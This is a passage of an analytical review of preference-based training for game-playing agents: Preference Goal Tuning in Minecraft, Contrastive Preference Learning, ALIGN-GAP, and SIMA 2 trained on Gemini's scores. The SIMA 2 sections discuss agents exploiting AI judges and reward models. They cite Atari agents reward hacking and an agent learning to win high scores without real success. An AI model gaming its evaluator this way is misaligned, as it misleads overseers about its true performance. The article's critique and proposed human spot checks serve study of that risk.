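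Small changes in action probabilities add up over a long trajectory. Suppose a new goal makes every action in the better trajectory 0.1% more likely and every action in the worse one 0.1% less likely. Over 600 steps, the changes in log-probability sum to about 0.6 and −0.6. With $\beta = 0.6$, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the model predicts the correct preference with a probability of 67% instead of 50%.

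### When luck decides which trajectory wins

The cancellation is sound, but an earlier step in the derivation is weaker. DPO starts from an ideal policy that produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $p(\tau \mid g_{\mathrm{ref}})\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$. Zhao and colleagues define $g^*$ as the goal that makes the agent produce trajectories with these probabilities. If the environment is random, there may be no goal, or even any policy, that does so.

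Suppose an agent opens a chest that contains a diamond half the time, scoring 1 if it finds the diamond and 0 if it finds nothing. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy would find a diamond in 73% of attempts, which no choice of actions can achieve.

When outcomes depend on luck, training can reinforce or discourage actions for results they didn't cause. For example, two rollouts may take equally good routes through a forest, but a monster appears on only one. Training then makes the actions on the monster-free route more likely and those on the other route less likely. If monsters are equally common on both routes, these errors average out over many pairs.

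Other errors don't average out. Suppose one route always yields two logs, while another yields three logs 60% of the time and none otherwise. The risky route yields fewer logs on average (1.8), but it wins 60% of comparisons with the safe one. If the agent chose each route half the time before preference training, then with $\beta = 0.6$ the loss is lowest when it takes the risky route 66% of the time.

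### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that people compare how good the agent's decisions were, not how much reward each clip contains. Its example is a task that gives a reward only at the goal. Two clips that end before the goal contain the same reward, but most people would prefer the one in which the agent moves towards the goal.

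The quality of a decision is its advantage $A^*(s,a)$, the expected result of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ minus the expected result of acting optimally from $s$. The advantage averages over everything the game might do next, so luck after the decision doesn't change it. In the example of the two routes, choosing the risky one yields 0.2 fewer logs on average, whatever happened in a particular attempt.

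In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied, the advantage is tied directly to the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a^+_t \mid s^+_t) - \alpha\sum_t \gamma^t\log\pi(a^-_t \mid s^-_t)\right)\right]$$

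The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected clips, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps. The calculation is the same as DPO on trajectories, except for $\gamma$ and the missing reference policy. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited preferences of the kind they assume, the method finds the best policy even when the world is random. They also show that ordinary DPO is the special case in which each clip lasts one step and both clips start in the same situation.

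The proof's guarantee depends on who or what judges the rollouts. A person comparing decisions would prefer the safe route even when the risky one happened to yield more logs, but a program that counts logs would prefer the risky one. The proof therefore doesn't cover most of the experiments with Preference Goal Tuning, where a program ranked rollouts by their results. Human judges might also struggle to ignore how an attempt ended.

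The main experiments with Contrastive Preference Learning used six simulated robot-arm tasks and agents that began with a success rate of about 50%. A program calculated the preferences from an expert agent's advantages, so the labels were built to match the method's assumptions. When the agents received exact positions instead of images, the method outperformed earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With images, it beat reinforcement learning on a learned reward in four tasks when every pair of clips had a label, and performed about as well with fewer labels.

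The method had mixed results when trained on real human preferences, with only 100 or 500 per dataset. On four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, it scored well above a strong reward-model baseline on one (109.1 against 86.7), well below it on another (48.3 against 76.6) and close to it on the other two. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the poor result came from labels one person had assigned using fixed rules.

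### GROOT, an agent that takes videos as instructions

GROOT learned its latent goals from gameplay video, using two networks trained together. One turns a clip into a latent goal, and the other imitates the actions in the clip with that goal as an extra input. A KL penalty keeps the goal inferred from the whole clip close to the one inferred from its beginning, which discourages the first network from storing details useful only for copying that clip. To instruct the agent, a person shows it a clip of somebody doing the task.

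STEVE-1's latent goals describe a result, whereas GROOT's can also describe how to get there. To look for diamonds, for example, a player should dig down to a certain depth and then tunnel sideways. With one clip for each step, GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts, while STEVE-1 went too deep and found none. *GROOT* also reports that ten players compared videos of the agents on 30 tasks. On the Elo scale used in chess, their choices put GROOT 150 points ahead of STEVE-1, which is equivalent to winning about 70% of comparisons, but GROOT was still far behind people.

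GROOT's results vary a great deal with the clip used to specify the task. A video of someone chopping a tree also shows a particular forest, tool and way of walking, and the training data doesn't mark which of these matters. GROOT's developers suggested using human preferences to bring the latent goals closer to what people mean by their clips.

### How Preference Goal Tuning works

Preference Goal Tuning begins with an ordinary instruction, which is a video clip for GROOT and either a clip or a sentence for STEVE-1. The agent's encoder turns the instruction into a latent goal, $g_0$, and the agent attempts the task many times with that goal. A person or a program then sorts the rollouts into good and bad. Where the game supplies a reward, the highest-scoring rollouts count as good and the lowest-scoring as bad.

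The researchers pair good rollouts with bad ones at random and adjust the goal to lower the trajectory loss, with $g_0$ as the reference. For GROOT, they change 512 numbers and keep the network's 86 million parameters fixed. The agent then plays again with the new goal, $g_1$, and the cycle repeats. Results improved for up to three rounds.

The paper gives several figures for the number of rollouts: about 100 in the introduction, about 300 in the description of the method, and 500 in the list of settings. Of those 500, the best 150 and worst 150 were used for training. The 2026 revision lists 180 of each. Even three rounds of 500 would be far less play than VPT's 1.4 million episodes of reinforcement learning, although VPT's task was much longer.

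Using only the best and worst rollouts could make the problem with luck worse. Suppose 250 of 500 rollouts take the safe route from the earlier example and 250 take the risky one. The best 150 would be the risky runs that yielded three logs, and the worst 150 would be the 100 risky runs that yielded nothing and 50 safe runs. The safe route would then appear only among the bad examples, although it is better on average.

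### Results on 17 tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks, 16 of them from the set that GROOT's developers created. They left out tasks that the agents always or never completed, as well as tasks for which the game records no reward, such as building. A human judge would be most useful for the excluded building tasks.

On average, results improved by 72.0% for GROOT and 81.6% for STEVE-1. These are relative gains, so a task with a very low starting rate can dominate the average. The table covers some of the tasks and gives success rates in percent, except for wood, where it gives the average reward.

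| Task | GROOT before | GROOT after | STEVE-1 before | STEVE-1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.73 | 3.90 |
| Collect dirt | 27.0 | 62.8 | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| Collect seagrass | 20.2 | 20.8 | 4.2 | 21.8 |
| Collect obsidian | 42.0 | 57.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Make a crafting table | 5.4 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Hunt animals | 31.2 | 39.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Use flint | 1.2 | 7.4 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
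| Enchant a sword | 15.0 | 18.4 | 0 | 0 |

GROOT's average gain was 72%, but 30 percentage points of that came from flint, where its success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a relative gain of 517%. Its median gain was 34%. On the 14 tasks measured by success rate, the median improvement was 8.5 percentage points, for example from 31% to about 40%.

STEVE-1 got worse at hunting. Its average gain of 81.6% excludes two tasks that it never completed, either before or after training. Counting those as no improvement would lower the average to 72.0%.

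The researchers also tested the tuned goals out of distribution by changing the starting place, the landscape, the tool or the position of an object. Most of the gains survived:

| Agent and conditions | Mean gain reported | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| GROOT, as in training | 72.0% | 34% |
| GROOT, out of distribution | 73.8% | 21% |
| STEVE-1, as in training | 81.6% | 30% |
| STEVE-1, out of distribution | 36.9% | 33% |

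These changes mainly test whether the agent can do the same task in new surroundings.

Most of the success rates are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit 500 attempts per task. If so, GROOT's successes with flint rose from 6 to 37, which is unlikely to be chance. Its gain with seagrass could easily be chance.

Only six of the 500 flint rollouts succeeded, so the 150 "good" ones would consist almost entirely of failures, unless the reward also recorded partial progress or the researchers collected extra rollouts. Most pairs would then compare two failures and provide almost no information. The rarity of successes could also help explain why STEVE-1 got worse at hunting, where its initial success rate was 2.9%, but the method worked well on seagrass, where the initial rate was nearly as low.

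Preference Goal Tuning also reduces the work of finding a good instruction. In wood collecting, the researchers began with five different instructions, and after repeated rounds each outperformed the best clip a person had chosen. They tested this only on wood collecting, which they had also used to choose the training settings.

### Changing the goal or the whole network

The same loss can update the whole network instead of the goal. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on six tasks with GROOT. The figures for wood and mining are average rewards, and the others are success rates in percent.

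| Task | Whole network, as in training | Goal only, as in training | Whole network, out of distribution | Goal only, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.46 | 3.62 | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| Use a stonecutter | 62.2 | 44.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Mine | 6.00 | 6.58 | 4.77 | 5.38 |
| Hunt animals | 39.8 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Collect pumpkins | 58.4 | 57.8 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Collect obsidian | 62.2 | 57.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

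Out of distribution, tuning only the goal did better than tuning the whole network on all six tasks, by an average of 13.4%. Most of the gaps are small, but if the two methods were equally good, one or the other would lead on all six only about once in 32 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a whole network trained on a few hundred rollouts memorises the surroundings. The goal is a vector of 512 numbers, so it can memorise much less.

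Other ways of training only part of the agent sometimes worked even better than training the goal. LoRA, which trains small additions to a network, used 393,000 trainable parameters and reached 10.6% on obsidian out of distribution. VeRA, which trains 15,000, reached 27.4% on hunting. Limiting the number of trainable parameters may therefore matter more than training the goal in particular.

Storing a separate goal for each task also means that learning one task can't damage performance on another. However, the experiments showed little such damage even when the whole network was trained. After training on four tasks in turn, it still collected obsidian in 61.2% of attempts, compared with 62.2% when trained on that task alone.

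### Why cloning the good rollouts often failed

An even simpler method is to clone the good rollouts and ignore the bad ones. Jelley and colleagues did this successfully in Bleeding Edge, but in Minecraft it often made GROOT worse. The cloning runs used twice as many good rollouts as the preference training runs, so that both methods trained on the same amount of data.

| Task | Original goal | Goal after cloning good rollouts | Goal after preference training |
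|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Collect obsidian | 42.0% | 18.2% | 57.2% |
| Mine | 4.91 | 4.76 | 6.58 |
| Collect pumpkins | 48.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

The obsidian result is odd because an agent that perfectly learned how it acts in its own successful rollouts should succeed at least as often as before. The size of the goal vector doesn't explain this on its own, since cloning with the whole network gave an even lower success rate of 15.0%.

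Zhao and colleagues explain that good examples alone don't show an agent what to avoid. It probably also helps that good and bad rollouts share most of their actions. If the agent walks and looks around similarly in both, preference training raises and lowers the probability of those actions about equally, so it mostly changes the actions that separate success from failure. Cloning weights every step equally, so hundreds of ordinary actions can outweigh a few decisive ones. In Bleeding Edge, unlike in Minecraft, the good runs headed for a different place from the others.

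The doubled dataset may have contributed to cloning's unreliable results. If it came from the same 500 rollouts, the best 300 would have included about 90 failures on a task with a 42% success rate. The cloning loss also has no reference term to keep the goal near its starting point. The experiment is good evidence that this version of cloning was unreliable, but it doesn't show that a stricter selection would fail. In the robot-arm experiments, Hejna and colleagues found that their preference loss consistently beat cloning the best rollouts.

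### Crafting items and finding a missing skill

To test longer tasks, Zhao and colleagues combined GROOT with JARVIS-1, a planner that breaks a task into smaller ones. The agent began in a forest and had 1,000 steps to make one of five wooden items, such as a boat or a large chest. For the hardest item, the tuned goals raised success from 37.8% to 64.9%.

Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so 1,000 steps last only 50 seconds. A script handled the crafting, so GROOT mainly had to gather wood. Because an item needs a fixed number of logs, a modest increase in the average number collected can greatly raise the success rate. The result shows that a tuned goal still works as part of a plan, but it is weak evidence about tasks that require many different skills.

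Preference Goal Tuning needs at least a few good rollouts to prefer over the others. GROOT produced none when it had to use a trident, because it never succeeded with ordinary clips as instructions. The researchers instead recorded 20 human attempts and adjusted the goal by behavior cloning on them, after which the agent occasionally succeeded. Its network hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to produce the necessary actions, which the original clips had failed to elicit.

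### The task that people ranked

Because human labels were expensive, the researchers used them for only one task, climbing a nearby hill step by step. People ranked rollouts, and training used 40 good and 40 bad ones. Human comparisons of the resulting agents then gave these TrueSkill ratings:

| Conditions | Original GROOT | Whole network trained | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 24.8 ± 0.9 | 25.4 ± 0.9 | 26.0 ± 0.9 |
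| Out of distribution | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 25.0 ± 1.2 | 26.0 ± 1.2 |

The tuned goal came first both times, but the gaps are no larger than the uncertainty. With TrueSkill's usual settings, a lead of 1.2 points corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in this ranking is not high.

For all 17 tasks in the main results, the preferences came from the game's coded rewards, which were also used to measure success, although the conclusion of the paper's first version describes the method as using "a small amount of human preference data". The results show that the method can raise a known score with little play, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work for a designer whose preferences a program can't check.

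### Matching the style of recorded players

ALIGN-GAP, described in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (2025), starts with agents trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Such an agent may score highly but play unlike any person. ALIGN-GAP uses ten recorded episodes to try to move the agent towards the style of a cautious beginner, a player racing to finish or a collector of bonus items.

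Unlike Preference Goal Tuning, ALIGN-GAP trains a reward model, which learns to score clips from the recordings above clips of the agent. The agent's new reward is this score minus the score its original actions would have earned in the same situations, so the agent gains nothing for behaviour it already had. Training moves gradually from the game's reward to the new one because a sudden switch can severely reduce performance. In one test with a simulated running robot, training on the reward model alone reduced the robot's ordinary score from about 103 to zero, while ALIGN-GAP finished within one point of the target player's 105.

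ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target style in 10 of 12 tests with simulated robots, as measured by the reward that had produced that style. The "human" players in these tests were other agents trained with different rewards. The researchers also tested two Atari games, using recordings from a public collection of play by learning agents. There is therefore little evidence that ALIGN-GAP can match real people.

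The preferences also only rank the recorded play above the agent's. ALIGN-GAP could learn to play like somebody racing to the finish, but a designer who liked that player's speed and disliked their recklessness would have no way to express that distinction.

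## SIMA 2, with Gemini setting tasks and scoring attempts, 2025

For most tasks, Preference Goal Tuning relied on Minecraft's coded rewards to rank the agent's attempts. Most commercial games give outsiders no direct signal, such as a reward, when a player gathers berries or finds a campfire. For SIMA 2, a game agent announced in November 2025, Google DeepMind instead used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to score videos of the agent's attempts out of 100.

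Training on these scores appears to have improved the agent in a game it had not played before, without any human recordings of that game. But most of the evidence comes from the same judge that supplied the training scores.

### SIMA 1, trained by imitation

SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* describes the first version, from 2024. It followed typed instructions in commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim, and in research environments, including an updated Playhouse. It learned by behaviour cloning, mostly on instructions that take less than about ten seconds, such as "go to your ship". During play it used classifier-free guidance, as STEVE-1 had, to follow the instruction more closely.

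DeepMind tested SIMA 1 on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. Where no program could check the result, several people (typically five) who had played the game for at least 16 hours each judged a video of the attempt. They had to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. On a set of No Man's Sky tasks, the agent succeeded 34% of the time. Experienced players succeeded 60% of the time, and some failed because they opened a menu they didn't need.

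A version without language input succeeded in 11% of attempts. This comparison matters because an agent can sometimes guess the task without the instruction, for example when it sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board. SIMA 1 also did 67% better on average than agents trained on a single environment, so practice in one game helped in others.

### A language model that plays games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and faster models. The agent receives recent images of the screen, the user's instructions and its own earlier text. It outputs text, which a program converts into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can also write replies to the user and notes to itself. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it noted that the red house was the target and went there.

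Gemini could hardly play without this extra training. On coded tests in the ten training environments, ordinary Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, although the team had worked hard on the prompts.

Most of the training data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, so their descriptions cover what happened but not necessarily what they were trying to do. Others followed live instructions from a second person, as in the Playhouse. The team cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.

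Recordings of play don't contain the player's reasoning, so the SIMA Team chose a relatively small number of successful examples and had Gemini Pro write thoughts and dialogue to fit what the player saw and did. This "bridge data" trains the agent to connect words with actions, although the players' actual reasons may have been different.

The team mixed all this with Gemini's non-game training data to keep the model from losing its other abilities, which only partly worked. Compared with the same Gemini model without the game training, the finished agent scored 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls the losses minor, which understates those in mathematics and science.

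### Reinforcement learning on coded checks

After cloning, the team trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Each task had a saved starting point, an instruction and a checking program. Participants explored random points in the games and suggested things to do there. The team also ran the checking programs over human recordings to find moments when a player had achieved something, and paired each moment with a nearby starting point. The team removed tasks that people could not finish in time.

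During reinforcement learning, the agent earned reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game world. Some tasks gave additional rewards for following instructions more closely. The paper doesn't mention rewards from human preferences at this stage. It reports the effect of reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and science scores but not on play, so how much this training contributed to the game results is unknown.

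### Who or what scored each result

The SIMA Team used several kinds of judge, and the results are not equally strong evidence.

| Test | What decided the score |
|---|---|
| Research environments and Minecraft | A program with access to the game's internal state |
| Coded tasks in commercial games, including ASKA | A program that checks on-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's key presses |
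| Other tasks in six of the commercial training games | Five human ratings of each video |
| Self-improvement on fixed tasks in ASKA and in Genie 3 worlds | Gemini |

The tests were harder than those for SIMA 1. In suitable tasks, the on-screen text that signals success had to stay visible for several seconds. Some tasks also limited how much the agent could do after finishing, to test whether it had recognised it was done. SIMA 1 scored lower on these tests than it had in 2024.

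### Results in the training games

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives average success rates of 65% for SIMA 2, 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. SIMA 2 closed 34 points of the 40-point gap between SIMA 1 and people. The article doesn't say whether people or programs scored these attempts, but the SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate under both kinds of scoring, so the improvement probably didn't come from a quirk in the checking programs.

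The comparison with people is less convincing. Human players had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds. They often ran out of time because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection was slow or the controls were fiddly. They did better without the limits, and the untimed results are more relevant to a designer who wants an agent as capable as a human player. Removing the limits helped people substantially in combat, where SIMA 2 was still weak. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack before it runs away.

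### Results in unseen games

SIMA 2 did not train on recordings from ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, or from Minecraft. Programs scored the tests in both games, and SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. The Minecraft tests covered 50 kinds of task, and the agents attempted each kind from 15 starting configurations. SIMA 1 managed only two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 managed 26, or 52%. If a single success was enough for a kind to count, SIMA 2's success rate across all attempts could be far below 52%.

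Minecraft was also unseen only in a narrow sense, because Gemini's general training included plenty of information about the game. ASKA is a better test of play in an unfamiliar game, since it only became available in June 2024.

The SIMA Team also tested people who played games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of sampled ASKA tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person playing the game for the first time. However, people learned the basics within two or three tasks, after which the researchers no longer considered them beginners. SIMA 2 was still far from perfect in both games, and the team wanted it to improve by learning from its own attempts rather than more human demonstrations.

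### How the self-improvement loop works

The loop uses three models, all based on Gemini:

1. The task setter gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from its current position in the game.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. The judge receives a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team adds the attempt and its score to a store of the agent's experience.
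5. The agent trains on this store, and the new version goes back to the game.

The task setter can also receive the agent's recent results and assign more tasks of the kind it does badly.

The paper does not explain how training uses the scores in the last step. If the team trained the agent to imitate only the high-scoring attempts, the method would be preference fine-tuning with an AI judge. With reinforcement learning, the team could also have used the low scores to discourage mistakes.

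The SIMA Team calls the judge a reward model, but it is Gemini, a general vision-language model, with a prompt. It was not trained on judgements of SIMA 2's play, whereas DeepMind trained the Playhouse reward model on human marks. Gemini can apply written criteria, while MineCLIP, an earlier automatic judge, could measure only how well a clip matched a sentence. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly, so unnecessary actions lower the score.

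### Learning to play ASKA

The team first tested the loop without the task setter, using a fixed list of tasks in ASKA such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire". At the start, the agent scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of training (the paper's text doesn't give the number), it scored at least 50 on all of them. Its average score also rose above that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

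Gemini gave all these scores, including those for the human players. The agent had trained to raise its score, while the people presumably had not seen the rubric. A person who stopped to look around before gathering berries could lose points. The result shows that the agent became very good at getting high scores from Gemini, but is weak evidence that the agent plays better than people.

The team could have checked this more independently, because it had already tested the original SIMA 2 with programs that detected success in ASKA. The paper doesn't report how the improved agent did on those tests.

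A second experiment provides better evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and it was prompted to focus on skills needed to progress through the game, such as crafting and building. The original agent had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which looks quite different from those in its training games, so the task setter gave it extra practice using it. Researchers then started a new game and gave the improved agent step-by-step instructions. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than either SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

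An agent can't build a shelter merely by getting Gemini to overrate its attempts, so at least some of the improvement must be real. But the people giving the instructions could have affected how far each agent got, and the paper doesn't report whether they knew which version they were instructing or how many times the test was repeated.

SIMA 2 learned in ASKA without human recordings of that game, but its earlier training had relied heavily on recordings from other games. People also decided what the task setter should focus on and what the judge should reward. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), nonetheless describes the agent as improving entirely without human demonstrations or intervention.

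### Training in generated worlds

Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that generates a 3D world from a text description or an image and updates it as the user moves around. These worlds have no quest log or menu to check, so a coded test of success would be hard to write. Gemini again scored the attempts.

The tasks mostly involved finding things. SIMA 2 trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

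The results in the natural scenes show that the agent had learned more than the layout of its training worlds. However, Gemini scored the attempts in both settings, so scores could have risen in both if the agent had learned to do something Gemini overrates, such as walking confidently towards the nearest brightly coloured object. A gain of 25 points also doesn't mean that the success rate rose by 25 points, since part of the gain could come from taking a more direct route.

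### How well does the judge agree with people?

The SIMA Team adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge's scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts in a small dataset. The team does not report how often they matched, or whether it tested the prompt on other pairs. It had also collected human judgments of whether attempts succeeded, partly to calibrate reward models, so it probably had the data for a fuller check.

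Agreement between the judge and people on which of two attempts is better would not show that 50 is the right pass mark. Suppose the judge gives two failed attempts 45 and 30, and a person agrees that the first was better. If the judge added 20 points to every score, the attempts would get 65 and 50. The person would still agree with the order, but the judge would count both failures as successes.

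An agent can still improve when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose 20% of the agent's attempts succeed, and the judge passes 90% of successes and a random 10% of failures. About 69% of the attempts it passes are then real successes. If the agent learns to reproduce exactly the mix of attempts that passed, its success rate rises to about 69%, and to about 95% after another round.

Systematic scoring mistakes are worse than random ones. In the next example, the task is to go to a rain collector, but the judge can't tell a rain collector from a barrel, so it may pass attempts that end at a barrel. The agent again learns to reproduce the attempts that passed, including the wrong ones.

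| | Before training | After one round | After more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to the rain collector | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent goes to the barrel | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent goes to neither | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Real success rate | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The training helps at first because SIMA 2 stops wandering off. After that, Gemini gives perfect scores even though SIMA 2 is wrong half the time, and further rounds of training change nothing.

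This kind of mistake is especially concerning when the agent and the judge are both built from Gemini, because they may misread the same objects. A task setter based on Gemini could make this worse by calling the barrel a rain collector in its instruction. But recognising a finished task is often easier than doing it, and the judge sees the whole video. The judge may therefore catch many of the agent's mistakes, but the paper doesn't measure how many.

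Reward hacking is another risk. Ibarz and colleagues saw Atari agents exploit reward models that were no longer being trained, and the SIMA Team doesn't describe updating its judge as the agent improved. As a simple safeguard, people could rate a random sample of the passing attempts after each round, without knowing the judge's scores. The team already had human raters for its other tests.

Better judges would also help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* claims that a newer model for robots detects success from images and video more accurately than the models it was compared with. This is Google's own claim about robotics, so it is little evidence of how well Gemini can judge attempts in ASKA.

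### Judging success is different from knowing what people prefer

The judge mainly assesses whether the agent carried out the instruction. In this work, intent means the content of an instruction, which another Gemini model provides when the full loop is running. The human preferences used to adjust the prompt also concerned which attempt completed the task more successfully. They didn't cover whether a designer would prefer, for example, an agent that plays cautiously or one that leaves the best berries for other players.

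The rubric's one preference about style is that the agent should avoid unnecessary actions. SIMA 1's human judges applied a similar rule. The rule suits an agent that takes orders, but a designer might want a companion character to explore a little or stop to look at the view. Training on this rubric would discourage that, even if the player enjoyed it.

A designer could presumably change the rubric by writing a sentence or two, which would take much less work than collecting thousands of comparisons. This may turn out to be the most useful feature of a general model as a judge, but the SIMA Team did not test it. A preference that is easy to write down can still be hard to judge from video. A single sentence could have expressed the preference for one jumppad that Jelley and colleagues' reward model learned from examples. It is less clear what sentence would make Gemini's scores match a particular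 designer's view of which of two waterfalls is more beautiful. The designer would still have to compare some attempts personally to check whether the scores matched.

### Developments in 2026

Google DeepMind released SIMA 2 as a limited research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. As of late 2026, nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of it. NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who called the result interesting and described playing in real time from the screen alone as "hard mode". He was giving an informed opinion and did not report a test of his own.

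SIMA 2 also seems to have no direct successor yet. In August, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presented it as the company's general game agent. The paper also described a research partnership on EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one world and plans can take months. The research will start in an offline copy of the game. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a new version of the world generator with sound and more advanced physics, which could give agents like SIMA 2 more varied places to practise.

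Other Google DeepMind researchers had agents play Minecraft that month by writing code instead of using a keyboard and mouse. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* reports that four agents running on the Gemini 4 Argon model defeated the game's final boss after about 27 hours, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* adds that the software gave the agents structured information about the world that human players don't get in that form, and that the result comes from one run on the easy setting. The run is impressive evidence of long-term planning, but it doesn't test whether an agent can learn to play from the screen by training on another model's scores.

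## Training on coded rewards and in learned simulators, 2025–2026

Game agents can also go beyond imitation without a judge like Gemini. Of five agents trained on recorded play in 2025 and early 2026, two were then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards based on in-game events, while the other three learned only from recordings. The developers don't describe using human preferences to train any of the five. A preference method has to outperform these agents, or do something they can't, to justify the human effort it requires.

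### Agents that stopped at imitation

NitroGen, NVIDIA's agent for more than 1,000 games, was not trained on feedback. Magne and colleagues trained it further only by cloning, on games they had left out of the original data, and suggest reinforcement learning as future work. With 30 hours of recordings from a new 3D role-playing game, the pre-trained agent completed 52% more combat tasks than an agent trained from scratch, but only 5% more of the tasks specific to that game.

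*Lumine* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that plays the open-world game Genshin Impact. The agent learned by imitating 1,731 hours of recorded play, then 200 hours with instructions attached, then 15 hours with written reasoning. Its training used no rewards or preferences, yet it finished a main storyline that takes people about five hours and carried out more than 80% of short instructions.

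*Lumine* gives two reasons why reinforcement learning is hard in commercial games. Outsiders usually can't read the game's internal state or get a reward from it, and running thousands of copies at once is impractical because each one needs a graphics processor. A studio mostly avoids the first problem because it can read the state of its own game, but it still faces the second.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes another ByteDance agent, trained on more than 20,000 hours of play. One later stage is called "reinforcement fine-tuning", but it uses neither game rewards nor human preferences. When the agent has failed to predict the player's action, it writes a thought and predicts again. The developers keep the thought for training only if the new prediction matches what the player did. This ties the agent's reasoning more closely to its actions, but the developers also discard thoughts that lead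 to better moves than the player's, so the stage can't correct bad habits in the recordings.

### 100,000 tasks with a yes-or-no reward

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) used a coded reward on a much wider range of tasks than VPT's single route to a diamond pickaxe. They started from ROCKET-2, a Minecraft agent that had learned by imitation to act on an object outlined in a picture. The picture is taken from a different position than the agent's, so the agent has to work out where the object is.

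A program generates each task by picking a random place in a random world and putting blocks or animals nearby. It then moves the player some distance away, takes a picture and chooses a visible object as the target. The program calculates where the object appears in the picture from the coordinates of the object and the camera, and an image model traces the outline. The program then moves the player to a new starting point. The agent has to approach, break, use or hunt the target, and receives a reward only if the game's internal state shows that it did.

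Cai and colleagues trained the agent on about 100,000 of these tasks, using PPO with a KL penalty. The average success rate during training rose from 7% to 28%. The cloned agent's success rate in archery was less than 1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 28%.

Agents trained without imitation failed to learn the tasks. Without the KL penalty, performance fluctuated and then collapsed late in training, even though the reward came directly from the game. This is consistent with VPT, where a correct reward didn't stop the agent from losing useful skills.

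Training on easier tasks also helped with the hard ones. An agent trained on equal numbers of targets about 20, 40 and 60 blocks away learned faster than one trained only on targets 60 blocks away. A yes-or-no reward provides almost no information while an agent nearly always fails. The Bleeding Edge agent had the same problem when it started on the wrong side of the island.

An experiment took about three days and collected about 500 frames a second, for a total of roughly 1,800 hours of play at Minecraft's normal speed. That is less than 1% of what VPT's reinforcement learning used. The tasks were also far shorter, and the hardest test allowed only 30 seconds.

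In that test, the target was out of sight at the start. Cai and colleagues' trained agent succeeded 48% of the time, while most other Minecraft agents succeeded only on easier kinds of task. The comparison favours their agent because the test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks.

Cai and colleagues also gave STEVE-1 the same kind of reinforcement learning, with sentences as goals, and its success rate stayed near zero. They attribute this to the use of language, because a sentence gives little help in finding an object that is out of sight. That is plausible, but STEVE-1 also differs in its network and earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language.

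### From Minecraft to a robot car

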